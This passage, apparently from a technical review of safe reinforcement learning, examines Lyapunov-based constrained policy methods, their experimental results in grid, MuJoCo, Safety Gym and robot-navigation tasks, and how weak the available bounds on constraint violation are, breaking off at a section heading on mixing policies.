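In the 2018 experiments of Chow and colleagues, a vehicle crosses a 25-by-25 grid (625 states). It starts in one corner and has to reach a randomly placed destination on the far side in as few moves as possible. Every step on an obstacle has a constraint cost of 1. In the standard setting, obstacles cover 30 percent of the grid, and each move has a 5 percent chance that noise sends the vehicle to a random neighbouring square. Each result is an average over 20 trials.

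With exact values, safe policy iteration and a related algorithm, safe value iteration, both stayed within the constraint limit at every obstacle density, but safe value iteration's task performance fell as the obstacles became denser. Chow and colleagues attribute this drop to numerical instability, which also made the Lagrangian method break the limit at high densities. On a larger grid of 60 by 60 squares, safe policy iteration took about 25 minutes (about 60 policy updates of 25 seconds each), while a linear program that finds the exact optimum took more than two and a half hours.

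In the learning experiments, the agents used neural networks and did not know the transition probabilities. The limit was either 1 or 5. The agents received their position either as a one-hot vector (a list of zeros with a single 1 marking their square) or as an image of the whole map. Chow and colleagues compared safe DQN and safe DPI with unconstrained versions of the same algorithms and with a Lagrangian method whose weight they tuned with an extensive search.

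Safe DQN and safe DPI learned to reach the destination within the limit, and sometimes earned returns similar to those of the unconstrained agents. Once either algorithm had found a safe policy, its later policies were all safe. The Lagrangian agents often had lower returns and broke the limit more often. With a limit of 5 and one-hot input, they did not stay safe throughout training.

This would follow from Proposition 1 if the networks' errors were small. The proposition does not cover the start of training, since the agents started from a randomised baseline that was probably infeasible. Averaging can also hide unsafe policies. With a limit of 1, nineteen trials at a cost of 0.3 and one at 10 average about 0.8.

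Part of the improvement in safety would have come from learning the task. A shortest route takes 36 moves on average, so an agent that follows one without avoiding obstacles crosses about 11 obstacles, compared with about 30 for an agent that moves at random. Since 11 is still well above both limits, the safe agents must also have learned to avoid obstacles.

The grid would have been a good place to measure the critic's errors. It has 625 states and known transition probabilities, so the true constraint value of any learned policy can be calculated. Chow and colleagues plotted returns and constraint costs, but did not plot the critic's estimates against the true values. The policies may have stayed safe because the estimates were accurate, or because the errors made the agents cautious.

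### Four continuous-control tasks

Chow and colleagues tested the continuous-action algorithms on four tasks in the MuJoCo simulator, with ten random seeds each. The tasks involve HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot; Point, a simple moving mass; and Ant, a four-legged robot. In the gathering tasks, the robot collects apples and should avoid bombs.

| Task | Steps per episode | Constraint cost | Limit for DDPG | Limit for PPO |
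|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah-Safe | 200 | 1 per step at a speed above 1 | 50 | 50 |
| Point-Circle | 65 | 1 per step outside a central strip | 7 | 7 |
| Point-Gather | 15 | 1 per bomb | 4 | 2 |
| Ant-Gather | up to 500 | 1 per bomb | 10 | 5 |

According to Chow and colleagues, their Lyapunov algorithms quickly brought the constraint cost below the limit and kept it there, while the Lagrangian method fluctuated around the limit and the unconstrained agents exceeded it. Projecting the action often led to faster learning and fewer violations than projecting the policy's parameters. On Point-Circle, the Lagrangian method did about as well as the Lyapunov algorithms with PPO, but with DDPG it had a much higher return and exceeded the limit more often.

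Some of these limits are easy to meet. HalfCheetah is allowed to exceed its speed limit in a quarter of all steps. Ant-Gather has only eight bombs, so if each counts once, no policy can exceed the DDPG limit of 10. In both gathering tasks, the ordinary reward also penalizes bombs, so even an unconstrained agent has a reason to avoid them.

The DDPG versions usually learned faster, but the PPO versions controlled the constraint cost better and could meet lower limits. Chow and colleagues attribute DDPG's weaker control to covariate shift, meaning that older policies generated much of its training data. This is plausible, since replayed data can bias the critic in several ways, but the two versions also differ in how they train the critic and restrict the size of each update, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of replay. The different limits also make the versions harder to compare.

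The researchers also tried many configurations of each algorithm and reported the one with the best combination of return and constraint satisfaction. They searched the same way for every algorithm, so the search does not obviously favour their own. But the reported curves look safer than a typical first attempt would be. On a real robot, every discarded configuration would have caused its own violations.

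The reported results also omit the number of unsafe policies each algorithm produced. Even if a curve soon settles below the limit, some of the first policies may have exceeded it, and safe training is supposed to prevent such policies.

### Robot navigation

In the navigation task, a simulated robot has to reach a goal 5 to 10 metres away without a map. It detects obstacles with a noisy laser scanner that has a range of 5 metres. The constraint cost is the robot's speed while it touches an obstacle, so faster collisions have a higher cost. Each episode lasts 100 steps, with no discounting.

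Over 50 runs, every algorithm settled above the limit of 100. Chow and colleagues suspect that approximation error, randomness and the strictness of the limit contributed to this. The strict limit cannot be the whole explanation, because a robot that stands still has no constraint cost, so a feasible policy exists however low the limit is. A strict limit should have led to poor task performance instead of a violation. In the 2019 version, they add that satisfying constraints in real-world problems usually takes much more training data than maximising return.

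It is also hard to tell how strict a limit of 100 is. The published formula divides the speed by the number of steps, so a robot touching an obstacle for the entire episode at 7 km/h would have a total cost of only about 2. The plotted costs must therefore be on a different scale.

The Lyapunov algorithms still had higher success rates than the unconstrained and Lagrangian agents, where success meant that the robot reached the goal before its collisions had used up the limit. This is compatible with an average cost above the limit, because a few episodes with severe collisions can raise the average. In a larger building, with goals up to 15 metres away, all the success rates fell with distance, but the Lyapunov algorithms kept their advantage and had lower constraint costs.

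Chow and colleagues then put a policy trained with SDDPG-a on a 150-kilogram Fetch robot. The robot drove a total of 500 metres through an office, completing 12 trips five times each. They report that it reliably avoided furniture, walls and people, and sometimes stopped when it could not find a clear path. It also wobbled in a way the simulated robot had not, probably because its wheels slipped.

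The trial is evidence that a policy trained in simulation can work in a real building. The robot was running a finished policy, so the trial does not test safety during training. The researchers report no constraint cost or collision count for the real robot, and they did not run a competing algorithm on it. Even if all 60 trips had no collisions, the true rate could be as high as one collision in 20 trips (at 95 percent confidence).

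### From "guaranteeing" to "enforcing"

The safety claims became weaker between the two versions of the continuous-control paper. In the 2019 abstract, Chow and colleagues describe their algorithms as "guaranteeing near-constraint satisfaction for every policy update". In the 2020 version, they replaced "guaranteeing" with "enforcing" and called the agent's policies "near-safe" instead of "safe".

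Chow and colleagues acknowledge in both versions of the paper that their argument for safety ignores function approximation errors, but they concede only in the 2020 version that there is "no provable safety guarantee". They also describe the safeguard update more cautiously in 2020, saying only that it further decreases the constraint cost, whereas in 2019 they wrote that it "ensures near-constraint satisfaction".

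The weaker wording more accurately describes what the proof covers. It doesn't reflect worse results, because the simulated tasks, their limits and the failure to meet the limit in navigation are the same in both versions.

### An independent test in Safety Gym

Sikchi and colleagues tested SDDPG independently while developing their method, Lyapunov Barrier Policy Optimization (LBPO). They used Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot moves to a series of goals or pushes a box to them while avoiding hazards. The original code for SDDPG was not available, so they wrote their own version of the variant that projects actions.

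Sikchi and colleagues found a practical problem with the safety layer. Each new baseline consists of a network and a layer, and the layer uses the previous baseline's action, so a program would have to store every earlier policy to calculate the current action. Training a single network to imitate the corrected policy avoids this, but the imitation is imperfect, and they blame its errors for frequent constraint violations.

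LBPO uses the same per-state constraint but replaces the projection with a barrier, a penalty that grows without limit as the policy approaches the edge of the allowance:

$$-\beta\log\Big(\hat\epsilon-\big[\hat Q_D(x,\pi_\theta(x))-\hat Q_D(x,\pi_B(x))\big]\Big).$$

Each update uses only the slope of this penalty at the baseline, where the difference in square brackets is zero. The slope there is $\beta/\hat\epsilon$ times the slope of the constraint critic. In effect, LBPO adds the constraint cost to the task cost with a weight of $\beta/\hat\epsilon$, which rises as the budget shrinks. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\beta=0.005$, the weight is 0.1 when the budget is 5, and 1 when the budget is 0.5. A limit on the KL divergence keeps the step small.

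In LBPO, Sikchi and colleagues calculate the budget from the costs observed under the current policy, so the budget does not grow when the critic underestimates the total cost. The critic can still make errors when comparing actions, and they recommend a larger $\beta$ as a margin against these. They also trained the critic only on fresh data and obtained the first baseline by training on the constraint cost alone.

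Each algorithm trained for 20 million steps on 12 tasks, with a constraint limit of 25 and three random seeds. On the four tasks with a four-legged robot, all the safe algorithms earned almost no reward, and all except the Lagrangian method had few violations, so those tasks are not very informative. The table averages the results over the eight tasks with the two simpler robots. PPO ignores the constraint, and its return is the standard of comparison for the others.

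| Algorithm | Share of policies over the limit | Return compared with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | almost 100% | 100% |
| PPO with a Lagrangian penalty | 53% | 47% |
| CPO | 55% | 21% |
| SDDPG (new implementation) | 49% | 30% |
| BACKTRACK | 68% | 45% |
| LBPO | 6% | 38% |

About half of SDDPG's policies were unsafe, roughly the same share as for the Lagrangian method, which does not guarantee safety during training. This is much worse than the results of Chow and his co-authors suggest, but the tasks are different and the new implementation may lack details that mattered in the original. SDDPG's share of unsafe policies varied widely, from 12 percent on one pushing task to 98 percent on a task where a point robot moves to goals among many hazards. On the point-robot task, even training on the constraint cost alone did not produce a safe policy, so the algorithms had no feasible baseline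 to start from. LBPO's share of unsafe policies on that task was 34 percent, by far its highest.

Sikchi and colleagues designed a simple algorithm, BACKTRACK, to test how much the recovery step contributes. It maximises the reward while the current policy is safe and minimises the constraint cost while it is unsafe, without constraining the policy update. They conclude that this behaviour is enough to explain the results of CPO and SDDPG.

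Their own figures only partly support this. SDDPG had a smaller share of unsafe policies than BACKTRACK on six of the eight tasks, and CPO did on seven, but their returns were lower on average. The constraints seem to have made the agents somewhat safer but reduced their reward, although three seeds are too few to be sure of the smaller differences.

Few of LBPO's policies were unsafe, which is strong evidence that a method based on the Lyapunov constraint can avoid most violations even with a learned critic. The comparison does not show why, because the barrier, the measured budget, the fresh data and the limit on step size could all have contributed.

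### When the critic has too little data

Sikchi and colleagues also ran the most direct test of how critic errors affect violations. In a small problem, an agent starts at the origin of a plane and takes ten noisy steps. Its reward and its constraint cost both equal its distance from the origin, so increasing the reward also increases the constraint cost, which has a limit of 2. They varied the number of samples used to estimate the constraint critic and added up the violations over 100 rounds of training, with five seeds.

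As the number of samples fell, violations increased quickly for CPO and SDDPG, while LBPO was more robust. This result agrees with the inequality for the true constraint cost, since a critic trained on fewer samples has larger random errors and the policy update tends to select actions whose cost the critic underestimates. The test does not cover errors that persist even with plenty of data, such as those of a critic that lags behind the policy.

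### Comparing learned safety with the truth

Huh and Yang (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Probabilistic Reachability and Safety Specifications*, did compare a critic's judgements with true values. Their aim was to find the safe states, from which some policy can keep the probability of ever entering a forbidden region at or below a limit $\alpha$. This probability takes the place of the constraint value, and it has to stay within the limit for every start state already known to be safe. Their constant auxiliary cost is therefore the smallest allowance that any of these states permits:

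$$\epsilon=\min_{x}\frac{\alpha-D_{\pi_B}(x)}{T_{\pi_B}(x)},$$

where $T_{\pi_B}(x)$ is the expected number of steps until the episode ends or the agent enters the forbidden region. If the estimates are noisy, the minimum tends to be too small, which makes the agent more cautious.

Huh and Yang tested two versions. The plain version always looks for the safest policy. The exploratory version also uses a second policy that takes as much risk as the Lyapunov constraint allows, so that the agent collects data near the edge of the safe region. With exact values, both would keep the agent within the limit, and the known safe region would never shrink. Huh and Yang acknowledge that these guarantees "cannot be strictly satisfied" in practice, because the agent can only estimate the probability.

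In the first test, an agent controlled the position and speed of an object on a line. The algorithms used a table with a separate entry for each state and action, and the limit was $\alpha=0.2$. Dynamic programming provided the true probabilities. After 100 million steps, the exploratory version had identified 44 percent of the safe states on average, compared with 34 percent for ordinary Q-learning. The exploratory version also classified some unsafe states as safe, even though every estimate had started close to 1, the most pessimistic value.

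The second test used neural networks and a simulated two-joint robot arm, with ten random seeds. The table shows the share of all states that the critic classified as safe even though no policy starting from them could stay within the limit.

| Algorithm | Unsafe states classified as safe |
|---|---|
| Ordinary actor-critic | 7.30% |
| Plain Lyapunov version | 5.22% |
| Exploratory Lyapunov version | 4.10% |

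These figures understate the critic's dangerous errors. The test counts the critic as correct in states where the best policy would be safe but the current policy is not, even if the critic underestimates the current policy's risk. The percentages are also shares of all states, so the error rate among states classified as safe is higher. The ground truth is approximate, because Huh and Yang calculated it without friction.

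To reduce critic error, they started the critic's estimates near 1, trained it for 100,000 steps before changing the policy, and filled a fifth of every training batch with unsafe examples so that the network would not forget them. They also trained two critics and used the lower of the two estimated risks in the training target, to prevent the target from being far too high. This may have been counterproductive, because taking the minimum pushes the estimate toward understating the risk.

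Huh and Yang don't report the total number of violations, but they tracked the share of the last 100 episodes that ended safely, which had to be at least 80 percent. All the agents met this requirement in the first test, although a cap on episode length reduced the chances of failure. With the robot arm, the exploratory version switched to its safer policy whenever the share fell below 80 percent. This check relies on observed outcomes, so it can detect a problem that the critic misses, but only after several unsafe episodes.

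### Estimating the critic's uncertainty

In *Lyapunov-based uncertainty-aware safe reinforcement learning* (2021), Jeddi, Dehghani and Shafieezadeh object that safe DQN needs a feasible policy to start from, which is often unknown in real tasks. They also note that neural networks tend to be overconfident about situations unlike their training data. Their method combines safe DQN's Lyapunov construction with an estimate of the networks' uncertainty.

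The estimate comes from an ensemble of networks, each trained on a different random selection of the data (bootstrapping). The program also switches off random units when it makes predictions (dropout). It uses the spread of the predictions to estimate the probability that an action will violate the constraint, and the agent chooses the action that looks safest. For tasks where the agent cannot observe everything at once, a transformer, a type of network that weighs earlier observations by their relevance, gives it a memory.

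Jeddi and colleagues tested the method on grids with fixed and moving obstacles, some of them only partly visible to the agent. They report significant improvements in task performance and constraint satisfaction.

The ensemble addresses errors in comparing actions more directly than errors in the total cost. Jeddi and colleagues calculate the budget with a formula from safe DQN, which uses the constraint network's estimate at the start state and includes no margin for uncertainty. Bootstrapping makes the networks vary more than different initial weights alone would, but it cannot reveal a hazard that is missing from the data.

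## Which statements of bounded violation survive?

A user who wants an agent to learn on a real robot needs a bound on how far the expected constraint cost can exceed the limit. Several such bounds are valid, but most either depend on assumptions the user cannot check or allow an excess larger than any cost the robot could incur.

### The conditional error bound

The most direct bound applies when every output of the constraint critic is within $\eta$ of the true value. For $\gamma=0.99$ and a total variation distance (TV) of at most 0.1 between the old and new policies, a policy that satisfies the learned constraint in every state then exceeds the limit by at most $21\eta$. This holds for any critic, including a neural network.

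A user can check part of this. Both policies are known functions, so the user can calculate the left-hand side of the learned constraint and the distance between the policies in any number of sampled states. But the user can't calculate $\eta$ this way, because it depends on the true constraint values, which are unknown. Theory can supply $\eta$ for a lookup table. For neural critics, the available theorems mostly bound an average error, and the exceptions cover networks or problems unlike those in the experiments.

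The averaged form of the bound needs only the critic's Bellman residual, averaged over the states that the new policy visits. This average can be estimated from observed TD errors, but a user who has collected complete trajectories under the new policy has already measured its constraint cost and no longer needs the critic. Along each trajectory, the critic's intermediate estimates cancel, so the discounted sum of the TD errors is the observed constraint cost minus the estimate at the start state. (Achiam and colleagues derive the averaged version of this identity in an appendix, with an arbitrary function in place of the critic.)

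### A tighter limit

Chow and colleagues suggest running the algorithm with the limit $d_0(1-\delta)$ instead of $d_0$. If $E$ is a valid bound on the violation caused by estimation errors, the new policy's true cost is at most $d_0(1-\delta)+E$. So the original limit holds whenever $\delta d_0\ge E$.

With a critic accurate to within 1 and the bound of 21, HalfCheetah's limit of 50 requires a $\delta$ of 0.42, which leaves a working limit of 29. Safety Gym's limit of 25 would require a $\delta$ of 0.84 and leave a working limit of 4. For Point-Circle's limit of 7, no margin is large enough, because even a working limit of zero would not cover an error of 21.

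Smaller policy updates are often a better remedy than a larger margin. At TV $=0.01$, the bound drops from 21 to 3, and $\delta=0.06$ is enough for the limit of 50. The agent learns more slowly, but it can eventually use most of its allowance. Smaller updates do not reduce the level error, however, so $E$ never drops below $\eta$ in this bound.

The baseline also has to meet the tighter limit. A baseline with a constraint value of 40 is feasible for a limit of 50, but with a working limit of 29 its budget is negative, and the algorithm has to recover even though the baseline satisfies the original limit. There must also be some policy that can reach 29.

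Since $E$ is unknown, the user has to guess $\delta$. They can reasonably raise it until the observed costs stay below $d_0$, but then the evidence for safety is the observed costs, and the theorem adds no further evidence.

Achiam and colleagues instead build in a margin by adding an extra cost to each step. In their experiments, this is a learned model's estimate of the probability that the robot will enter an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps. If the values are exact, a policy that keeps the raised cost within the limit keeps the original cost below the limit by at least the expected total of the extra costs. This puts the margin near the hazards, where the agent is most likely to need it. CPO nearly met the constraint without the extra cost, and adding it removed almost all of the remaining excess. Chow and colleagues object that designing such a cost requires knowledge of the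 environment. A learned model can also be wrong in the same places as the critic. If the training data for both contains no collisions, the extra cost is zero where the margin should be largest.

### CPO's worst-case bound

CPO comes with a bound that does not mention the critic's errors at all. If $\delta$ now stands for the permitted KL divergence between successive policies, Achiam and colleagues prove that

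$$D_{\pi_+}(x_0)\ \le\ d_0+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $A_{\max}$ is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the new policy's expected constraint advantage.

The extra term accounts for the change in visited states, since CPO averages only over the states the baseline visits. The visit frequencies of the two policies can differ by up to $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the average total variation distance, and each shifted visit can carry an advantage of up to $A_{\max}$ that CPO's average misses. Summing over the discounted steps gives the other factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence, so a KL limit of 0.01 allows an average distance of up to 0.071.

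With $\gamma=0.99$, $\delta=0.01$ and $A_{\max}=1$, the permitted excess is about 1,400. If the constraint cost is at most 1 per step, the discounted total cannot exceed 100, so every policy satisfies the bound.

A simpler argument gives a better number. According to the identity from Kakade and Langford, the new policy's constraint cost exceeds the baseline's by its average advantage divided by $1-\gamma$. That average is at most $A_{\max}$, so every update from a feasible baseline satisfies

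$$D_{\pi_+}(x_0)\ \le\ d_0+\frac{A_{\max}}{1-\gamma}.$$

Here the permitted excess is 100, one-fourteenth of CPO's, and the inequality holds even for an update that ignores the constraint. CPO's bound is smaller only if $\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma<1-\gamma$. At $\gamma=0.99$, this requires a KL limit $\delta$ below about 0.00005.

A user cannot check $A_{\max}$ either, because it is a maximum over all states, including ones that neither policy visits, and it depends on the baseline's exact advantages. The theorem also assumes that the algorithm solves CPO's update problem exactly. *CSPO* calls that problem intractable, and CPO itself solves a local approximation.

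Achiam and colleagues describe an update that would satisfy the original limit if the advantages were exact. It moves the penalty into the constraint, so the predicted cost plus a multiple of the square root of the KL divergence must stay within $d_0$. They warn that the steps might be small. With the same numbers, the multiple is 14,000, and a budget of 2 allows a KL divergence of at most $2\times10^{-8}$, about 500,000 times smaller than the usual 0.01.

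In practice, CPO does far better than its bound. On the two tasks with a simple point robot, its constraint cost settled almost exactly at the limit. One reason is that CPO's sampled approximations of the expected cost and the task objective match the true quantities in value and slope at the current policy, as *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* notes. For short steps, the error therefore grows only with the square of the step size. The bound is looser because it must also hold for rare problems in which a small change of policy sends the robot somewhere much worse.

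### Zero violation with a known safe policy

A much stronger statement is available for small problems. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, study an agent that does not know the transition probabilities, rewards or constraint costs, but does know one policy whose expected constraint cost is strictly below the limit. With a probability the user chooses, say 95 percent, every policy the agent runs during training is feasible.

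The setting has $S$ states, $A$ actions, episodes of $\overline T$ steps without discounting, and $K$ episodes in total. The agent counts how often it has taken each action in each state at each step of the episode. From these records it calculates average costs $\hat d$ and estimated transition probabilities $\hat P$. After $N$ visits, each of these estimates is within $\beta=\sqrt{Z/N}$ of the truth, where $Z$ is a logarithm that depends on the size of the problem and the chosen confidence. The agent then raises the estimated cost to

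$$\hat d+(1+\overline T S)\,\beta .$$

The first $\beta$ covers the error in the average cost. The term $\overline T S\beta$ covers the errors in the transition probabilities, because the probability of each of the $S$ possible next states can be off by up to $\beta$, and the remaining cost from any of them is at most $\overline T$. The raised cost at each step is therefore at least the true cost plus the most that these errors could lower the estimate of the remaining cost. Summing over the steps shows that the estimated total cost of any policy is at least its true total cost.

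The agent chooses only among policies whose estimated total is at most $d_0$. Liu and colleagues call these policies pessimistically safe, and they are feasible by the argument above. The agent picks the one with the highest optimistic estimate of reward, which makes it explore.

This construction avoids two problems of the Lyapunov method. First, overestimating costs always makes the agent more cautious, because the construction compares a policy's whole estimated cost with the limit. Second, the error bounds hold for all states, actions and steps at once, so they cover every policy the optimiser might select and prevent it from finding one that looks safe only because of an error.

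At the beginning, there is too little data for any policy to pass, even the known safe baseline. The agent then runs the baseline until the baseline's estimated cost falls below the midpoint between its true cost and the limit. This can take a long time. In the ten-decision example, the baseline has a cost of 1 and the limit is 2. With ten million episodes in total and 95 percent confidence, the formula keeps the agent on its baseline for about 2.2 million episodes if the average costs are roughly right. Most of these episodes are needed because the formula allows for unknown transitions, although this example has only one state and so no transitions to learn. Without that allowance, about 18,000 episodes would be enough.

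The agent also loses reward. Regret is the total reward lost over $K$ episodes in comparison with the best feasible policy. Up to logarithms and terms that do not grow with $K$, Liu and colleagues bound it by

$$\frac{\overline T^{\,3}}{d_0-D_{\pi_B}(x_0)}\sqrt{S^3AK}.$$

The loss per episode therefore shrinks like $1/\sqrt K$. An earlier algorithm that lets the total violation grow like $\sqrt K$ has a regret bound smaller by the factor $\overline T/(d_0-D_{\pi_B}(x_0))$. The denominator is the budget, so a safe policy that only just meets the limit is of little use. In the ten-decision example, requiring zero violation makes the bound ten times larger.

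The user does not need to know the safe policy's cost exactly, since Liu and colleagues point out that any upper bound below $d_0$ is enough. In the Lyapunov method, however, an estimate that is slightly too low directly inflates the budget. The user can obtain an upper bound by running the safe policy many times, and can therefore test the main safety assumption before learning starts.

The remaining assumption is that the problem is finite and small and that the agent observes its true state. This assumption fails for a robot with a laser scanner, which almost never receives the same reading twice. Nearly every count would stay at zero or one, so the agent would never leave its baseline.

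### Later versions of the guarantee

Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, keep the zero violation and reduce the regret bound to

$$\frac{\overline T^{\,2.5}}{d_0-D_{\pi_B}(x_0)}\sqrt{S^2AK}.$$

Yu and colleagues' algorithm, DOPE+, improves on DOPE, whose bound has $\overline T^{\,3}$ in place of $\overline T^{\,2.5}$, by using a smaller allowance for unknown transitions. DOPE's allowance is set as if the remaining cost could differ by as much as $\overline T$ at every step. But the random variation in an episode's total cost is limited, so the remaining cost cannot vary that much at every step, and DOPE+ takes this into account. Yu and colleagues also noticed that DOPE's allowance can increase as data accumulate, which its proof does not permit, and suggested a correction.

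When the budget is a fixed share of the episode length, the new bound has the best possible dependence on $\overline T$. But such bounds only describe growth rates, and their constants are very large. With ten states, two actions, ten steps and ten million episodes, one term of the DOPE+ allowance still adds about 60,000 to the estimated cost of a single step after a million visits, although the true cost of that step is at most 1.

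*Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) extends zero violation to larger problems, provided that rewards, costs and transition probabilities are linear in known features. The agent switches between a known safe policy and learned randomised policies. The largest term of the regret bound is $\overline T^{\,4}n^{5/2}\sqrt K/\xi$, where $n$ is the number of features and $\xi$ is the safe policy's margin. With ten features, ten steps per episode and a margin of 1, this term guarantees nothing better than losing the whole reward in every episode until about $10^{11}$ episodes have passed, even ignoring constants and logarithms. The number of states no longer matters, which is progress towards large problems. But a neural network learns its features during training, and a user has no way to check that the environment is linear in them.

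### Without a known safe policy

All these guarantees depend on the safe policy. Yu and colleagues explain that it is hard to do without one because the agent starts with no information about the environment, so its first policy is a guess.

Liu and colleagues also analyse the case where some unknown policy achieves a known cost below the limit. The agent tightens the limit by $\epsilon_k$ in episode $k$ and reduces the tightening over time. This tightening is the same idea as the margin of Chow and colleagues, except that a theorem determines its size. With high probability, the total violation then stays below a constant, however long the agent trains.

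The constant can be very large. The tightened problem may have no solution until $\epsilon_k$ is smaller than the gap between the limit and the achievable cost. With ten states, two actions, ten steps, a gap of 1 and 95 percent confidence, it takes about 80 billion episodes under the formula to bring the tightening down to half the gap. The bound on the total violation includes the largest possible excess in each of these episodes. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm violates the constraint in its initial episodes.

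"Total violation" also has a special meaning here. It is the sum over episodes of the policy's expected cost minus the limit, so a cautious policy can offset a dangerous one. Yu and colleagues warn that an agent can oscillate between the two and still have a total of zero. This happens in the ten-decision example when the critic halves the difference between actions. Every second policy exceeds the limit by 1, but the signed violations cancel.

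Such a sum is still useful when only the total harm matters. A company that pays for every damaged shelf may care only about the total bill, and a constant bound on the signed violation means the expected bill is at most $Kd_0$ plus that constant. For injuries to people, a user would want to count only the positive violations, or to have none.

Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo (2023), in *Safe Posterior Sampling for Constrained MDPs with Bounded Constraint Violation*, obtain a similar constant with less regret. Their agent keeps a probability distribution over possible environments and plans each episode for one drawn at random. They report that it outperforms the methods that need a safe policy in simulation. The theorem averages over the environments in the initial distribution as well as the randomness in each run, so the violation in a particular building could be much larger if such buildings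 are rare in that distribution. The user still has to specify a cost below the limit that is achievable in every environment in the distribution.

### Averages over many policies

For neural networks, the usual guarantee also bounds an average. *CRPO* (Xu, Liang and Lan, 2021) analyses an algorithm that resembles the BACKTRACK method from the Safety Gym comparison. In each round, the algorithm estimates the current policy's constraint cost with a TD critic. If the estimate is at most the limit plus a tolerance, it adds the policy to a list of accepted policies and takes a step that improves the reward. Otherwise, it takes a step that lowers the constraint cost. At the end, it outputs one of the accepted policies at random.

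For a two-layer network of width $m$ and $T$ rounds, Xu and colleagues prove that the expected violation is at most of the order of

$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)\sqrt T}+\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^{2.5}\,m^{1/8}},$$

leaving out a logarithm in the second term. More training shrinks only the first term. The second is the approximation error of the networks, and at $\gamma=0.99$ its first factor is 100,000. With the 128 units per layer of their experiments, the term is about 55,000, while the total discounted cost is at most 100 for unit costs. Bringing it down to 1 would take a width of $10^{40}$. The unknown constants could change these figures, but doubling the width reduces the term by only 8 percent.

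A wider network also needs more training. In the theorem, the algorithm can accept policies whose estimated cost exceeds the limit by up to a tolerance, which includes a term of order $m/((1-\gamma)\sqrt T)$. For $m=128$, it takes about 160 million rounds to bring this term down to 1.

Some of the assumptions are technical, such as a limit on how unevenly the policy's visits spread over the feature space. Another is that an infinitely wide network of a certain type can exactly represent every policy's constraint values. Xu and colleagues consider this assumption mild, and it may well be, but a user cannot check it without knowing those values.

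Even with a small number on the right-hand side, the statement would not limit the cost of each policy. If nine accepted policies each have a cost of 1 and the tenth has a cost of 11, their average meets the limit of 2. The algorithm's check should catch the tenth, but only if the critic estimates its cost correctly. The average also leaves out the policies that failed the check, even though the agent ran them to collect data and any harm they did was real. Naskar and Aggarwal's bound at least includes them, because it averages over all the policies in training.

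The experimental results were again much better than the theory guaranteed. On two simple balancing and swinging tasks with several constraints, CRPO's costs settled almost exactly at the limits. CRPO also met the limits sooner than a Lagrangian method with the best step size Xu and colleagues could find.

### Testing the new policy

A user can avoid the critic by running the new policy and recording the cost of each episode. This requires only that the episodes are independent, the policy stays fixed during the test, and the cost of an episode has a known maximum.

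Suppose that an episode's cost lies between 0 and $\overline T$, and that the user accepts a probability $\alpha$ of being wrong. By Hoeffding's inequality, which Liu and colleagues use for their single-step costs, the true expected cost exceeds the average of $n$ test episodes by more than $\Delta$ with probability at most $\exp(-2n\Delta^2/\overline T^{\,2})$. Setting this equal to $\alpha$ gives

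$$n=\frac{\overline T^{\,2}\ln(1/\alpha)}{2\Delta^2}.$$

On HalfCheetah, the maximum cost of an episode is 200 and the limit is 50. The new policy passes the test if its average cost there is at most $50-\Delta$.

| Margin $\Delta$ | Highest average that passes | Episodes for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 | 150 |
| 10 | 40 | 600 |
| 5 | 45 | 2,397 |
| 1 | 49 | 59,915 |

If the limit applies to the discounted cost with $\gamma=0.99$, the maximum discounted cost per episode is 86.6, and a margin of 5 requires only 450 episodes.

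A safe policy can still fail the test. With a margin of 5, a policy with a true cost of 45 fails about half the time. The same inequality guarantees a 95 percent chance of passing only if the true cost is 40 or lower, so the agent cannot reliably use the last fifth of its allowance.

Hoeffding's inequality assumes the worst case, in which half the episodes have no cost and the other half have the maximum. Real costs usually vary less. If their standard deviation is 20, a normal approximation needs only 44 episodes for a margin of 5. That approximation is risky when accidents are rare, because a sample without an accident doesn't reveal the variation accidents cause. The empirical Bernstein inequality, which Yu and colleagues use for transition probabilities, uses the observed variation and remains valid, but it needs about 615 episodes.

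Testing every policy update takes many episodes. The DDPG runs on HalfCheetah lasted about 50,000 episodes, so twenty tests of 2,397 episodes would take almost as many as the training itself. The chance of passing an unsafe policy at least once also grows with the number of tests. For 95 percent confidence that none of 1,000 tests passes an unsafe policy, each test needs about 7,900 episodes. These episodes must be new, because an update that used them for training may have selected a policy that happened to look safe on them.

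More seriously, the test runs a policy that may be unsafe. If the policy's true cost is 100, twice the limit, the user may not discover this until the robot has run a few dozen episodes at that cost.

### Testing without running the policy

High-confidence off-policy evaluation tries to avoid this by testing the new policy on data from the baseline. The simplest version weights the observed cost $D(\xi_j)$ of each trajectory by how much more likely the new policy was to choose the same actions:

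$$\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}D(\xi_j)\prod_t\frac{\pi_+(a_t|x_t)}{\pi_B(a_t|x_t)} .$$

The importance-weighted cost estimate equals the new policy's true cost on average, and it requires no critic or model. The user can calculate the weights exactly because all the action probabilities are known. The user then applies a confidence bound to the estimate, as in a direct test.

The weights multiply across decisions, however, so they become useless in long episodes. In the ten-decision example, suppose the baseline takes the shortcut with probability 0.2 and the new policy takes it with probability 0.4. Each shortcut doubles a trajectory's weight, and each safe choice multiplies it by 0.75. The average squared weight is $1.25^{10}$, or 9.3, so a hundred trajectories from the baseline give about as precise an estimate as roughly eleven from the new policy. That may be acceptable, but with 200 decisions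 the average squared weight is $1.25^{200}$, or about $2\times10^{19}$.

Keeping the new policy close to the baseline may not keep the weights small enough. Even if the new policy never makes any action more than 10 percent more likely than the baseline does, a weight can reach 190 million after 200 steps. Achieving the margin of 5 with Hoeffding's inequality then takes about $10^{20}$ episodes. The method also fails if the new policy takes actions that the baseline never takes, which is almost always the case when both policies are deterministic and actions are continuous.

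Achiam and colleagues designed CPO's constraint partly to avoid off-policy evaluation, which they describe as challenging. Fitted Q-evaluation does not multiply importance weights, but its error bound depends on coverage assumptions that are hard to check in large problems.

### Mixing the new policy with a safe one

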